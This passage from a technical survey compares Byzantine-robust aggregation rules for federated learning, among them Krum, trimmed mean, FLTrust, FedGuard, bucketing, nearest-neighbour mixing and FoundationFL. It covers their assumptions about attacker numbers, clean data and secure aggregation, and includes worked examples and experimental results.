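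*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the server's clean data to test client models instead of to compute a server update, which brings it closer to the prediction-based family. The server sends its clean examples to all clients, and each client has to include many copies of them in its training. A model trained as instructed will be very confident about these examples, usually more so than a model that an attacker has tampered with.

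To find out where to draw the line, the server prepares before any client joins:

1. It trains 100 models of its own on the copied examples, some normally and some while simulating known attacks.
2. It chooses one of the normally trained models as a reference, and measures how far each other model's confidence scores differ from the reference's.
3. It trains a classifier to tell normal models from attacked ones by these differences.

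During federated training, the server applies this classifier to each client's model and averages only the models that pass. If none passes, it keeps the model closest to the reference.

Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack in the same round. With strongly non-IID data, FedGuard reached 93% accuracy on MNIST and 87% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, while FLTrust reached 27% and 0.3%. LFR failed on MNIST, with 10% accuracy, but came within a percentage point of FedGuard on GTSRB.

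The comparison is unfair to FLTrust, however, because its root dataset was only 0.01% of the data, or about seven images for the ten digits of MNIST and about five for the 43 kinds of traffic sign. The smallest root dataset in the original FLTrust experiments had 50 examples. A server update from seven images will miss several digits, and honest clients that hold mainly those digits may well send updates that disagree with it. FedGuard can work with so few images because it only checks whether a client's model has learned them, so they need not represent the clients' data.

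FedGuard's weak point is that the clients know the test examples, so an attacker could train honestly on them while poisoning the rest of its data or adding a backdoor. The classifier learned from simulated versions of known attacks, and the experiments included no attacker who tried to pass the test this way. FedGuard also requires every client to do extra training in each round, which FLTrust avoids.

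## What the server must have: a limit on attackers, clean data and sight of each update

Every rule described so far relies on something that an ordinary federated server lacks. Krum and the trimmed mean need a limit on the number of attackers, LFR and FLTrust need clean examples, and all of them need access to each client's update.

### How many attackers each rule allows

For each rule, the table gives the number the operator must supply, the condition on that number, and the most attackers the condition allows.

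| Rule | Number to supply | Condition | Limit with 10 clients | Limit with 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | attackers, f | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | attackers, f | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean | values to cut at each end, b ≥ f | n > 2b | 4 | 49 |
| Median, geometric median | none | n > 2f | 4 | 49 |
| Zeno | clients to drop, b ≥ f | n > b | 9 | 99 |
| ERR, LFR | clients to drop, f | no proven limit | n/a | n/a |
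| FLTrust | none | no fixed limit | n/a | n/a |

Krum's condition ensures that each score includes at least one honest neighbour, even when all f attackers are also included. Bulyan's condition leaves at least three values per parameter to average in the second stage.

These conditions are necessary for a rule to work, but a server that meets them can still be unsafe. *FLTrust* reports that Krum's error on non-IID MNIST rose to 0.90 under the attack designed for it when 10% of the clients were malicious, far below the 48% in the table. The errors of the trimmed mean and the median exceeded 0.85 once 40% were malicious.

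### Guessing too low and guessing too high

An operator seldom knows the actual number of attackers, f, and has to guess a number, f̂, for the server to prepare for. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses the effect of a wrong guess.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. In the seven-client example, a trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end leaves one of the attackers' two −4s in the average and returns (−0.24, 0.06), so the first parameter moves backwards. If the attackers sent −400 instead, the first parameter would fall by about 79. Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a case in which training diverges from any starting point, even though ordinary gradient descent can minimise the loss.

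They prove this failure only for some rules. In the example, Krum set for one attacker would still reject clients 6 and 7 and return client 3's update. But Zeno set to drop one client would have to keep one of the attackers, and its average would be (0.00, 0.22), which would stop progress in the first parameter.

Guessing too high has a cost that no rule can avoid. Suppose 100 honest clients train a model with one parameter, and 80 propose 0 while 20 propose −1. A server that prepares for 20 attackers must allow for the possibility that the 20 are malicious. In that case the other 80 agree perfectly, so a robust rule has to return exactly 0. But the 20 are honest, and the correct mean is −0.2. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance among the clients is 0.16, a ratio of 0.25. The same argument with other numbers shows that the robustness coefficient can never be smaller than

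f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

When f̂ = f, this equals f/(n − 2f), the lower limit that applies to Multi-Krum and every other rule. For 100 clients with 10 attackers, the value is 0.125 if the server correctly prepares for 10, 0.29 if it prepares for 20 and 0.8 if it prepares for 40.

Chen, Zhang and Huang also describe a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit. The server replaces each update with the mean of its n − f̂ nearest neighbours and then runs Krum on the results. The factor is 84, so the formula is more useful for understanding how the error grows than for estimating its size. The error remaining after training is also proportional to how much the honest clients' gradients differ, so a high guess adds no error when their data is identical.

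Their experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and used the trimmed mean. In half of the runs, four clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers the server prepares for | None present, mild skew | None present, strong skew | Four present, mild skew | Four present, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 66 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 53 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 78 | 52 | 26 | 11 |
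| 4 | 78 | 48 | 76 | 55 |
| 5 | 78 | 47 | 76 | 50 |
| 7 | 78 | 43 | 74 | 44 |

With mild skew, preparing for one attacker too few reduces accuracy from 76% to 26%, while preparing for three too many reduces it by two points, which is a strong reason to overestimate the number of attackers. With strong skew, however, preparing for four attackers who never appear reduces accuracy from 66% to 48%.

The 26% probably makes the server's defence look better than it would be against coordinated attackers. Random noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the four noise values all fall on the same side of the honest ones in only one parameter out of eight. In the other seven, cutting three values at each end removes all four. Coordinated attackers could put their values on the same side in every parameter.

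With strong skew and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers (55%) than with none (48%). The rule averages eight values per parameter in both cases. With four attackers, some of the values it cuts are noise, and the eight it keeps come from 12 honest clients instead of 16, so the server discards a smaller share of the honest values.

### When the server samples its clients

In systems with many clients, the server draws only some of them each round, so f varies. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The probability of drawing exactly k attackers is

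C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Attackers among the ten | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% |

The expected number of attackers is two, but a server that sets f to 2 underestimates the number in 32% of rounds. Krum allows at most three attackers among ten clients, and 11% of rounds contain four or more. Bulyan allows only one, and 64% of rounds exceed that. In 2.5% of rounds, or about 13 in 500, at least half the clients are malicious, so the trimmed mean, the median and every other rule that relies on an honest majority lose their guarantees.

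The damage from one such round depends on whether anything limits the length of the aggregated update. Under the median, five colluding attackers among ten clients can move the model as far as they like. FLTrust never moves it farther than the length of the server update, and norm-bounding has a similar effect, so later rounds may repair the damage.

Drawing more clients per round makes it much less likely that attackers exceed the limit. With 25 clients from the same population, Krum allows 11 attackers, and only about one round in 5,400 has more. An operator who draws fewer clients has to leave a margin. Chen, Zhang and Huang note that an earlier convergence proof for sampled clients requires the server to assume a larger share of attackers in each round than the whole population contains.

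### Four to six hospitals

Hospitals that train a model together usually number fewer than ten, and with so few the conditions on n rule out some methods. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets from the FLamby benchmark, which keeps records split by the institution that held them. The datasets cover heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. The study consisted of 54,214 training runs, and each hospital took a turn as the attacker.

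| Rule | Four hospitals, one attacker | Six hospitals, one attacker | Six hospitals, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | valid | valid | valid |
| Geometric median | valid | valid | valid |
| Centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | valid | same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid |

With four hospitals and two attackers, half the participants are malicious and no rule is valid.

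When the server cuts the lowest and highest of four values, the trimmed mean equals the median, because it averages the middle two. The same happens when it cuts two values from each end of six.

Krum fails with four hospitals because it then scores each update by its distance to only one neighbour. An attacker can send a near-copy of the most unusual hospital's update. Those two updates become the closest pair and Krum returns one of them, so the attacker has chosen which hospital's update trains the model.

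### When data size decides the outcome

These conditions count every hospital equally, but operators may want a robust rule to weight hospitals by data size, as FedAvg does. On the skin lesion data, the largest centre holds 9,930 of the 18,597 training images (53.4%). Malkani found that weighting gives this centre complete control under two of the rules.

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and moves along them until it has passed half of the total weight. If one client holds more than half, the median is always that client's value. In the seven-client example, if client 5 held 51% of the data, the weighted median would be its own update, (0, 1). The weighted geometric median behaves the same way, because each update pulls on the result with a force equal to its weight, and a weight of 53.4% exceeds the total of the others. Weighted centred clipping still takes the other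 centres into account while everyone is honest, but if the largest centre attacks, it pulls harder than the other five combined.

Control by one centre does harm even without an attack. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 74.3% with weighted FedAvg but 43.1% with the weighted median. The five smaller centres gain at most 0.7 points from taking part in the collaboration.

When a client leaves, another can also end up with a majority of the data. Cleveland, the largest hospital in the heart disease dataset, has 40.9% of the patients. If Hungary drops out, Cleveland's share rises to 63.4% without any change to the settings.

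Malkani assumes that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully. The smallest skin lesion centre has 351 images and would have to claim at least 18,247 to take control.

### Who loses accuracy

To measure the effect of an attack, Malkani compared each attacked run with a run that left out the same hospital. The drop from the normal run to the run without the hospital is the loss from missing data, and any further drop is damage from the attack. The next table shows this comparison for the largest skin lesion centre. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the lesion classes, and changes are in percentage points. The average attack damage excludes the Little is Enough attack because that attack was built using the attacker's own honest update, which would distort the comparison.

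| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Change from missing data | Further change from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weighted | 54.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | 54.6 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | 48.8 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Multi-Krum, weighted | 52.7 | −17.5 | −1.7 |

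The weighted median ends at about 12% accuracy, close to random guessing. The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum stay accurate because the server first selects values or updates by count, then applies the weights only to those it keeps. Malkani recommends this order to operators who want to use weights.

Without the comparison runs, an operator might blame the rule for a loss that comes from missing data. When Cleveland attacked, the unweighted median lost 19.1 points from the absence of Cleveland's clean data and nothing further from the attack. More than half of that loss comes from how the median combines the three remaining hospitals, since unweighted FedAvg lost only 8.2 points from the same absence and weighted FedAvg only 1.9. Malkani therefore overstates the case in calling such a loss unavoidable.

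In runs without an attack, the unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to the hospital whose updates lay farthest from the others. In the heart disease dataset, this was the smallest hospital, Switzerland, which had 30 training patients and received roughly half to two thirds of an equal share of influence. In the skin lesion dataset, it was the largest hospital, whose influence fell to 0.48 of an equal share under the median. The smallest hospital in that dataset gained influence, and accuracy on its patients rose from 76.6% with unweighted FedAvg to 91.3% with the geometric median.

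Krum returns a single update, so it can depend heavily on one small participant. On the breast cancer data, it selected the update from Canada, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had selected all participants equally often. The resulting model correctly ranked 69% of comparable patient pairs by survival, compared with 82% for FedAvg. These figures are fairly noisy because the test data contain only 32 deaths.

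On the heart disease data, weighting raised FedAvg's average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. With the weighted median, the Swiss hospital had no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was only 58.8%.

Malkani considers unweighted centred clipping the best compromise. Without an attack, it came within 0.2 points of unweighted FedAvg on two datasets and beat FedAvg by 2.5 points on the third. However, Malkani tuned the clipping radius τ on validation data for each dataset. On the breast cancer data, an attack by the largest region also lowered centred clipping's score by 8.7 points but the median's by only 3.6. All the models were linear, so the results may not carry over to deep networks.

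### How much clean data is enough

A server with clean examples does not need an honest majority, but someone must produce those examples and keep them free of poison. According to *FLTrust*, Google had employees type on Gboard to create the clean dataset for next-word prediction.

Experiments with FLTrust on non-IID MNIST varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error under attack was about the same as FedAvg's without an attack, and adding more examples reduced FLTrust's error only slightly. The validation batches used by prediction-based rules have ranged from four images in Zeno to 5,000 in FedGreed.

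The figure of 100 comes from a task with ten classes and is not a general rule. If an operator draws examples at random from ten equally common classes, a sample of 20 misses about one class on average, while a sample of 50 misses any class only about one time in twenty. With 100 equally common classes, a random sample of 100 misses about 37 on average. Choosing a fixed number of examples from each class avoids the problem, provided the operator knows the classes.

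The server's data must also stay clean. *FLTrust* acknowledges that the rule may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or if the data come from the internet. In the seven-client example, suppose an insider reverses the labels so that the server update is (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). Clients 6 and 7, the attackers, then receive trust scores of 1 and all the honest clients receive 0, so the server would follow only the attackers' updates.

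### When one class dominates the root dataset

*FLTrust* also tested root datasets that contained too many examples of one class. The table gives error rates for root datasets of 100 examples. The attack designed for FLTrust is the adaptive one from the original experiments.

| Dataset and attack | 10% from one class | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID, none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
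| MNIST, IID, designed for Krum | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, non-IID, none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, non-IID, designed for Krum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, designed for FLTrust | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
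| CIFAR-10, designed for FLTrust | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Drawing up to 40% of the server's clean data from one class did little harm on any of the six datasets. The largest increase in error was 0.07, on CIFAR-10. When the share was 60%, at least one attack raised the error above 0.6 on four of the six datasets.

The model's accuracy without an attack gives an operator little reason to suspect the root dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of the root dataset from one class, the model's error was 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 under attack.

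The formula for FLTrust suggests why. With IID data, honest updates resemble one another, so a skewed server update lowers their trust scores by about the same amount. An equal reduction cancels out when the server divides by the sum of the scores. But if an attacker's score doesn't fall with the others, its share of the weight grows.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports a similar test on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions with 100 classes. The attack row gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients used the paper's own attack, in which malicious clients do not communicate with one another.

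| | 10% from one class | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 73.91 | 71.52 | 68.50 | 61.90 | 60.22 |
| Points lost to attack | 8.83 | 9.95 | 10.25 | 14.82 | 17.11 |

Here accuracy falls gradually instead of collapsing. If the root dataset contained 100 examples, as in the paper's other experiments, then at 90% only ten were left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes had none. The model still reached 60%, which suggests that the server update need not cover every class when the clients' data are IID, as they were here. Under attack, though, accuracy dropped to about 43%, compared with 65% for the least skewed root dataset.

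Both papers vary only the mix of classes in the root data. Root data can also differ from the clients' data in ways that class labels do not show, such as the camera used or the patients' age, but neither paper tests this.

### Whether the server may hold such data

Mouri and colleagues object that a root dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. Chen, Zhang and Huang make a similar point about rules that test updates on representative samples. Such samples may resemble the clients' own records, which raises a privacy concern, and the server cannot always obtain them.

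*FLTrust* replies that 100 examples are few enough for the operator's own staff to produce and label. If they do, the server holds no client data, and the privacy objection mostly no longer applies. This works for digits and typing but less well for skin lesions, where patients must provide the examples and specialists must label them, and where a hundred pictures may not include rare conditions.

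The experiments did not test a root dataset made by employees. Both *FLTrust* and *XFED* drew their root examples from the same training data as the clients' examples, which is the kind of root dataset that the objection rules out. Employees may differ from customers in age, language and the words they type. The results for skewed classes suggest that FLTrust can tolerate some mismatch, but none of these experiments measured this one.

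Despite their objection, Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust wherever an operator can collect a small trusted dataset, because it was the most consistent defence in their tests. Where the operator can't, they recommend Multi-Krum, as long as fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

### What secure aggregation hides

*FLTrust* states that the server has full access to every client's update in every round, and the other rules need the same access. But an update can reveal a good deal about the client's data, and a server can sometimes reconstruct training images from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

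In the usual design, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum. Clients 1, 2 and 5 from the example could use the masks (7, −3) between clients 1 and 2, (−2, 5) between 1 and 5, and (4, 1) between 2 and 5.

| Client | Update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | (6.0, 2.0) |
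| 2 | (1.0, 0.2) | (−2.0, 4.2) |
| 5 | (0.0, 1.0) | (−2.0, −5.0) |
| Sum | (2.0, 1.2) | (2.0, 1.2) |

The server can learn nothing useful from any one of the three vectors on the right, but their sum is correct. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and let the remaining clients help remove the masks of any client that drops out during the round.

This suits FedAvg, which needs only a sum, but the robust rules stop working because the server can no longer measure the distance between two updates, the loss that one update causes or its angle to the server update. Even norm-bounding fails, since the server cannot measure an update's length. If all seven clients in the example used secure aggregation, the server would receive only (−4.0, 1.3). Client 6 could send (−400, 0), and the server could not tell which client had sent it.

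A server with clean data can still test the combined result and discard the whole round if the loss rises. That stops the damage but lets a single attacker block training. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, more than 90% of rounds contain at least one attacker.

### Adding up clients in groups

One compromise is to divide the clients into groups and use secure aggregation within each. The server sees one sum per group and applies a robust rule to the group averages.

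The difficulty is that one attacker can spoil a whole group. If the attackers end up in different groups, f of them spoil f groups, so a rule that needs an honest majority requires more than 2f groups. With groups of s clients, the condition is

n/s > 2f

Suppose the server divides the seven clients into {1, 6}, {2, 7} and {3, 4, 5}. The group averages are (−1.5, 0), (−1.5, 0.1) and (0.67, 0.37). Their median is (−1.5, 0.1), which moves the model backwards, whereas the median of the seven individual updates was (0.8, 0.0).

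Larger groups protect privacy better, but the same number of attackers can spoil a larger share of them. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, pairs give 50 groups, of which at most 20 are spoiled, so the median still works. Groups of five give only 20 groups, and if the server assigns clients at random, about 14 of them contain an attacker, so any rule that relies on a majority of clean groups fails. In a pair, though, the server sees the sum of just two updates, and either member could work out the other's update if it learned that sum.

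The condition is nearly impossible for small collaborations to meet. Malkani applies it to bucketing, which averages clients' updates in groups to even out differences between clients rather than to hide individual updates. Bucketing cannot work with four hospitals, or with six if two are malicious. With six hospitals, one of them malicious, it leaves three groups of two.

Grouping also changes which honest clients lose influence. A group average that includes client 5 is less unusual than client 5's own update, so a distance-based rule is more likely to keep the average. But when the server rejects a group, it discards the honest members' updates along with the attacker's.

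### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography can let the server check some properties of an update without seeing the update. In a zero-knowledge proof, the client convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client could prove that its update is no longer than T, which makes norm-bounding possible again. The proof doesn't restrict the update's direction, so an attacker can still send a harmful update of length T. The client also has to do extra work that grows with the size of the model, which may be a problem on a phone.

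Another approach uses two servers that do not share what clients send them. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and sends one to each server. The servers then carry out the aggregation rule together, without either seeing a client's update.

Some calculations are easy in this form. Suppose client 1 splits (1.0, 0.0) into (5, −3) and (−4, 3), and both servers know the server update g_0 = (0.8, 0.6). The first server computes the inner product of its part with g_0 and gets 2.2. The second gets −1.4. The two results add up to 0.8, which is client 1's trust score in the earlier example, because (1.0, 0.0) and g_0 both have length 1.

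Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the servers must exchange messages to do it, so a rule's overhead depends on how many of these multiplications it needs. For 100 clients and a model with a million parameters, Krum's distances require about 5 billion multiplications if the servers compute each pair separately. FLTrust needs about 100 million to compute the lengths of the updates, and another 100 million if the trust scores must stay hidden during the averaging.

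Loss-based rules fit this approach worst. The servers would have to run the whole model on validation examples once for every client, with the parameters hidden. That run includes steps, such as comparisons, that are much slower on hidden numbers. The median and the trimmed mean also need comparisons, because the servers have to sort the clients' values for every parameter.

The arrangement protects the clients only if the two servers are independent, so the operator has to find a second organisation that the clients trust not to collude with it. The output can also leak information. For example, if the servers publish trust scores, anyone who knows g_0 learns how closely each client's data agree with the root dataset.

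## Keeping honest clients whose data are unusual

An update of (0, 1), like client 5's, could come from an honest client with rare records or from an attacker who wants to raise the second parameter, and the server can't tell which from the update alone. Honest updates also vary widely under non-IID data, so attackers can send more extreme updates without standing out. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that Little is Enough and another older attack become much more effective when attackers scale them to this larger spread.

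An attack may contain no abnormal updates. In the Mimic attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client, so every update in the round is genuine, but the copied client counts several times and the others lose influence.

A distance-based rule drops client 5 because its update has too few close neighbours, and would probably keep it if enough similar clients took part. If a prediction-based rule or FLTrust rejects it because the server's clean data contain nothing like its records, more such clients would not help. The rule could exclude them all even if they were the majority. The operator can correct this by adding similar records to the server's data, but has to know what is missing.

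### The error that remains

No rule that uses only the updates can fully solve the problem. The example of 100 clients, 80 proposing 0 and 20 proposing −1, extends from one round to all of training. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance to its own best value, which is 0 for the 80 and −1 for the 20. The best model is then −0.2 if everyone is honest and 0 if the 20 are attackers. The server receives the same updates in every round in both cases, so it ends with the same model. Whatever that model is, it is at least 0.1 from the right answer in one of the two cases. Longer training or more data per client would not help.

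In general, let p be the share of clients in the smaller group and D the distance between the two best values. The two possible answers are pD apart, and the variance V when everyone is honest is p(1 − p)D². The squared error in the worse case is therefore at least

(pD/2)² = pV / (4(1 − p))

which grows with both the possible share of attackers and the honest spread. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same idea in its proof, constructing two training problems with different best models for which a robust rule returns the same result.

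The general lower bound, as *Fixing by Mixing* states it, concerns the average gradient of the honest clients at the final model, which would be zero at an optimum. No algorithm can guarantee a squared length below a constant times

(f/n)·G²

where G² is an upper limit on the variance among the honest clients' gradients. The result assumes smooth losses, whose gradients do not change abruptly, and a limit G² that holds for every possible model. Malicious clients may send anything, and the server does not know who they are. The algorithm must also work for every set of losses that meets these conditions, so a particular group of clients may do better than the bound suggests.

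The fixed limit G² is often unrealistic. If two clients have the losses w²/2 and 3w²/2, their gradients are w and 3w. The variance between them is w², which grows without limit as w moves away from 0. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore uses a more realistic condition, which lets the variance grow with the average gradient, up to G² plus B² times its squared length. In this example G is 0 and B² is a quarter. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the remaining squared error is then of order

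κG² / (1 − κB²)

and the guarantee disappears when κB² reaches 1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves that nobody can improve this formula using κ alone. The proof relies on an artificial rule that knows the honest mean and deliberately misses it by as much as κ allows, so real rules with the same κ may do better.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies a weaker attack, in which malicious clients change their labels but otherwise train normally. Under this attack, the error of a robust rule depends on how much honest clients differ, while the error of the plain mean depends on how far the poisoned gradients lie from the honest average. Plain averaging can therefore be safer when honest clients differ widely and flipped labels shift the gradients only moderately.

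The lower bound also does not apply to a server with clean data, because the server has more information than the updates alone. If its data included records like those of the 20 clients, those records would show that −1 is a plausible best value, but not how many clients really have such data.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Preparing for attackers who never appear can reduce accuracy, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Chen, Zhang and Huang. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. They also prove tight lower bounds on how fast gradient descent converges with such a rule.

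With no attackers present, the lower limit that Chen, Zhang and Huang derived becomes f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance of the honest updates. For a server that prepares for 20 attackers among 100 clients, this is 0.25 times the variance. Because the limit is proportional to the variance, an operator can lower it by making the updates more alike before the rule compares them.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes four methods for keeping honest clients whose data are unusual. Two shorten long updates, and the other two, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, average updates with one another. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed limit on update length helps against some attacks but is useless or harmful against others, so it proposes an adaptive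 limit.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced bucketing in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). The server divides the clients at random into small buckets, averages the updates in each bucket and passes the averages to Krum, the median or another rule. An average of s honest updates has roughly 1/s of the variance of a single update, so an unusual client stands out less.

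But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket, as with the groups in secure aggregation, and the number of spoiled buckets depends on the random draw. In the seven-client example, buckets of two leave one client alone in a fourth bucket. The two attackers have only a one-in-seven chance of sharing a bucket. Otherwise, they spoil two of the four buckets, and the median no longer has a majority of clean buckets.

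### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including the update itself, instead of averaging updates chosen at random. Chen, Zhang and Huang placed the same averaging step before Krum, but it can precede any aggregation rule.

In the example n − f is 5. Every honest client is closer to the other honest clients than to the attackers, so its five nearest updates, including its own, are the honest ones, and its update becomes their mean, (0.80, 0.26). Each attacker's five nearest updates are its own, the other attacker's and those of clients 5, 3 and 1, so its update becomes (−1.24, 0.22). The median of the original updates was (0.8, 0.0). The median of the seven new ones is (0.80, 0.26), exactly the honest mean, so client 5 now counts as much as any other honest client.

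In real data, honest clients seldom form one group with the attackers far outside it. Suppose the attackers, clients 6 and 7, send (−0.2, 0), as in the attack on Zeno. They are now closer to clients 1 to 4 than client 5 is, so each of these four mixes in one attacker's update instead of client 5's. All four become (0.76, 0.06), which is also the median and the result Zeno gave.

The estimate of f also matters, and in this example overestimating it by one removes the benefit. If the server assumed three attackers instead of two, each update would have only four neighbours. Clients 1 to 4 would then mix only with one another, and the median would be (1.0, 0.075), with nothing from client 5.

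*Fixing by Mixing* proves that NNM changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

NNM helps most when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, no rule can have a coefficient below about 0.001, but Krum's is at least about 1. Given the upper bound for Krum from Bareilles and colleagues, the formula guarantees a coefficient of at most about 0.055 for Krum with NNM. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, however, the guarantee is at most 6.72, slightly worse than the bound of 6.56 already known for Krum alone. NNM may still help in that case, but this theorem does not show it.

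The experiments are more encouraging. In one set, 17 clients trained on MNIST with strong label skew, and four of them used one of five attacks, including Little is Enough, Mimic and flipped labels. The table gives each rule's percentage accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. Plain averaging reached 98% without attackers.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
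| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Every rule has its highest worst-case accuracy when combined with NNM, but NNM is not the best option against every attack. Under the Little is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% with NNM. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so an operator could obtain them only by knowing when to stop.

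NNM raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy from 27% to 79%, which is hard to explain from the theory because the rule's coefficient already has the best possible order without NNM, provided attackers make up well under half the clients. The coefficient is evidently a poor guide to how well a rule does in practice. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an analysis of average rather than worst cases might explain the gain.

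Finding the neighbours takes about n²d operations, as in Krum, so a server that uses the median because it takes little computation with many clients would lose that advantage.

### FoundationFL: adding copies of one update

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, answer their title's question with no. Their method, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates to the clients' updates and then applies the ordinary median or trimmed mean:

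1. For each parameter, record the highest and the lowest value that any client sent. This gives two vectors of extremes.
2. Score each client by the distance from its update to the nearer of these two vectors.
3. Take the update with the highest score and add copies of it, by default half as many as there are clients.
4. Apply the median or the trimmed mean to the clients' updates and the copies together.

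The copies are meant to make the updates more uniform, so that attackers can't as easily disguise malicious updates as natural variation. The paper tests this on six datasets with twelve attacks, nine of them run on every dataset. By default, 20% of clients are malicious. The next table gives error rates under the Trim attack.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | Trimmed mean | With FoundationFL | Median | With FoundationFL |
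|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Smartphone activity | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Purchase | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

These large improvements persist when the data are more skewed. When each client had only four of the ten MNIST digits, the Trim attack raised the median's error to 0.58 when the median was used alone, but to only 0.11 when it was used with FoundationFL. With 45% malicious clients, the error on MNIST stayed at or below 0.12.

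It is less clear why the method works. In the seven-client example, the vectors of extremes are (1.2, 1.0) and (−4, 0). Client 5's update is 1.2 away from the nearer one, farther than any other client's, so the server copies it. With three copies, the median is (0.00, 0.15) and the trimmed mean is (0.30, 0.38), so client 5 now has too much influence instead of too little.

The same can happen in larger models. For parameter k, let M_k be half the distance between the two extremes, and u_k the update's deviation from their midpoint. The squared score works out as

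ΣM_k² + Σu_k² − 2·|ΣM_k·u_k|

The first term is the same for every client. The second increases with distance from the midpoint, and the third is small if upward and downward deviations balance. The highest score therefore goes to an atypical update that deviates strongly in both directions.

Attackers could exploit this. Suppose the honest values in a large model vary independently with equal spread. Of 100 clients, 20 are malicious and send the same vector, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the honest mean in half of the parameters and 1.5 below in the rest. That vector would get the highest score and the server would add 50 copies of it, so 70 of the 150 updates would be malicious. The median would move by about 1.5 standard deviations in each parameter, compared with 0.33 without FoundationFL.

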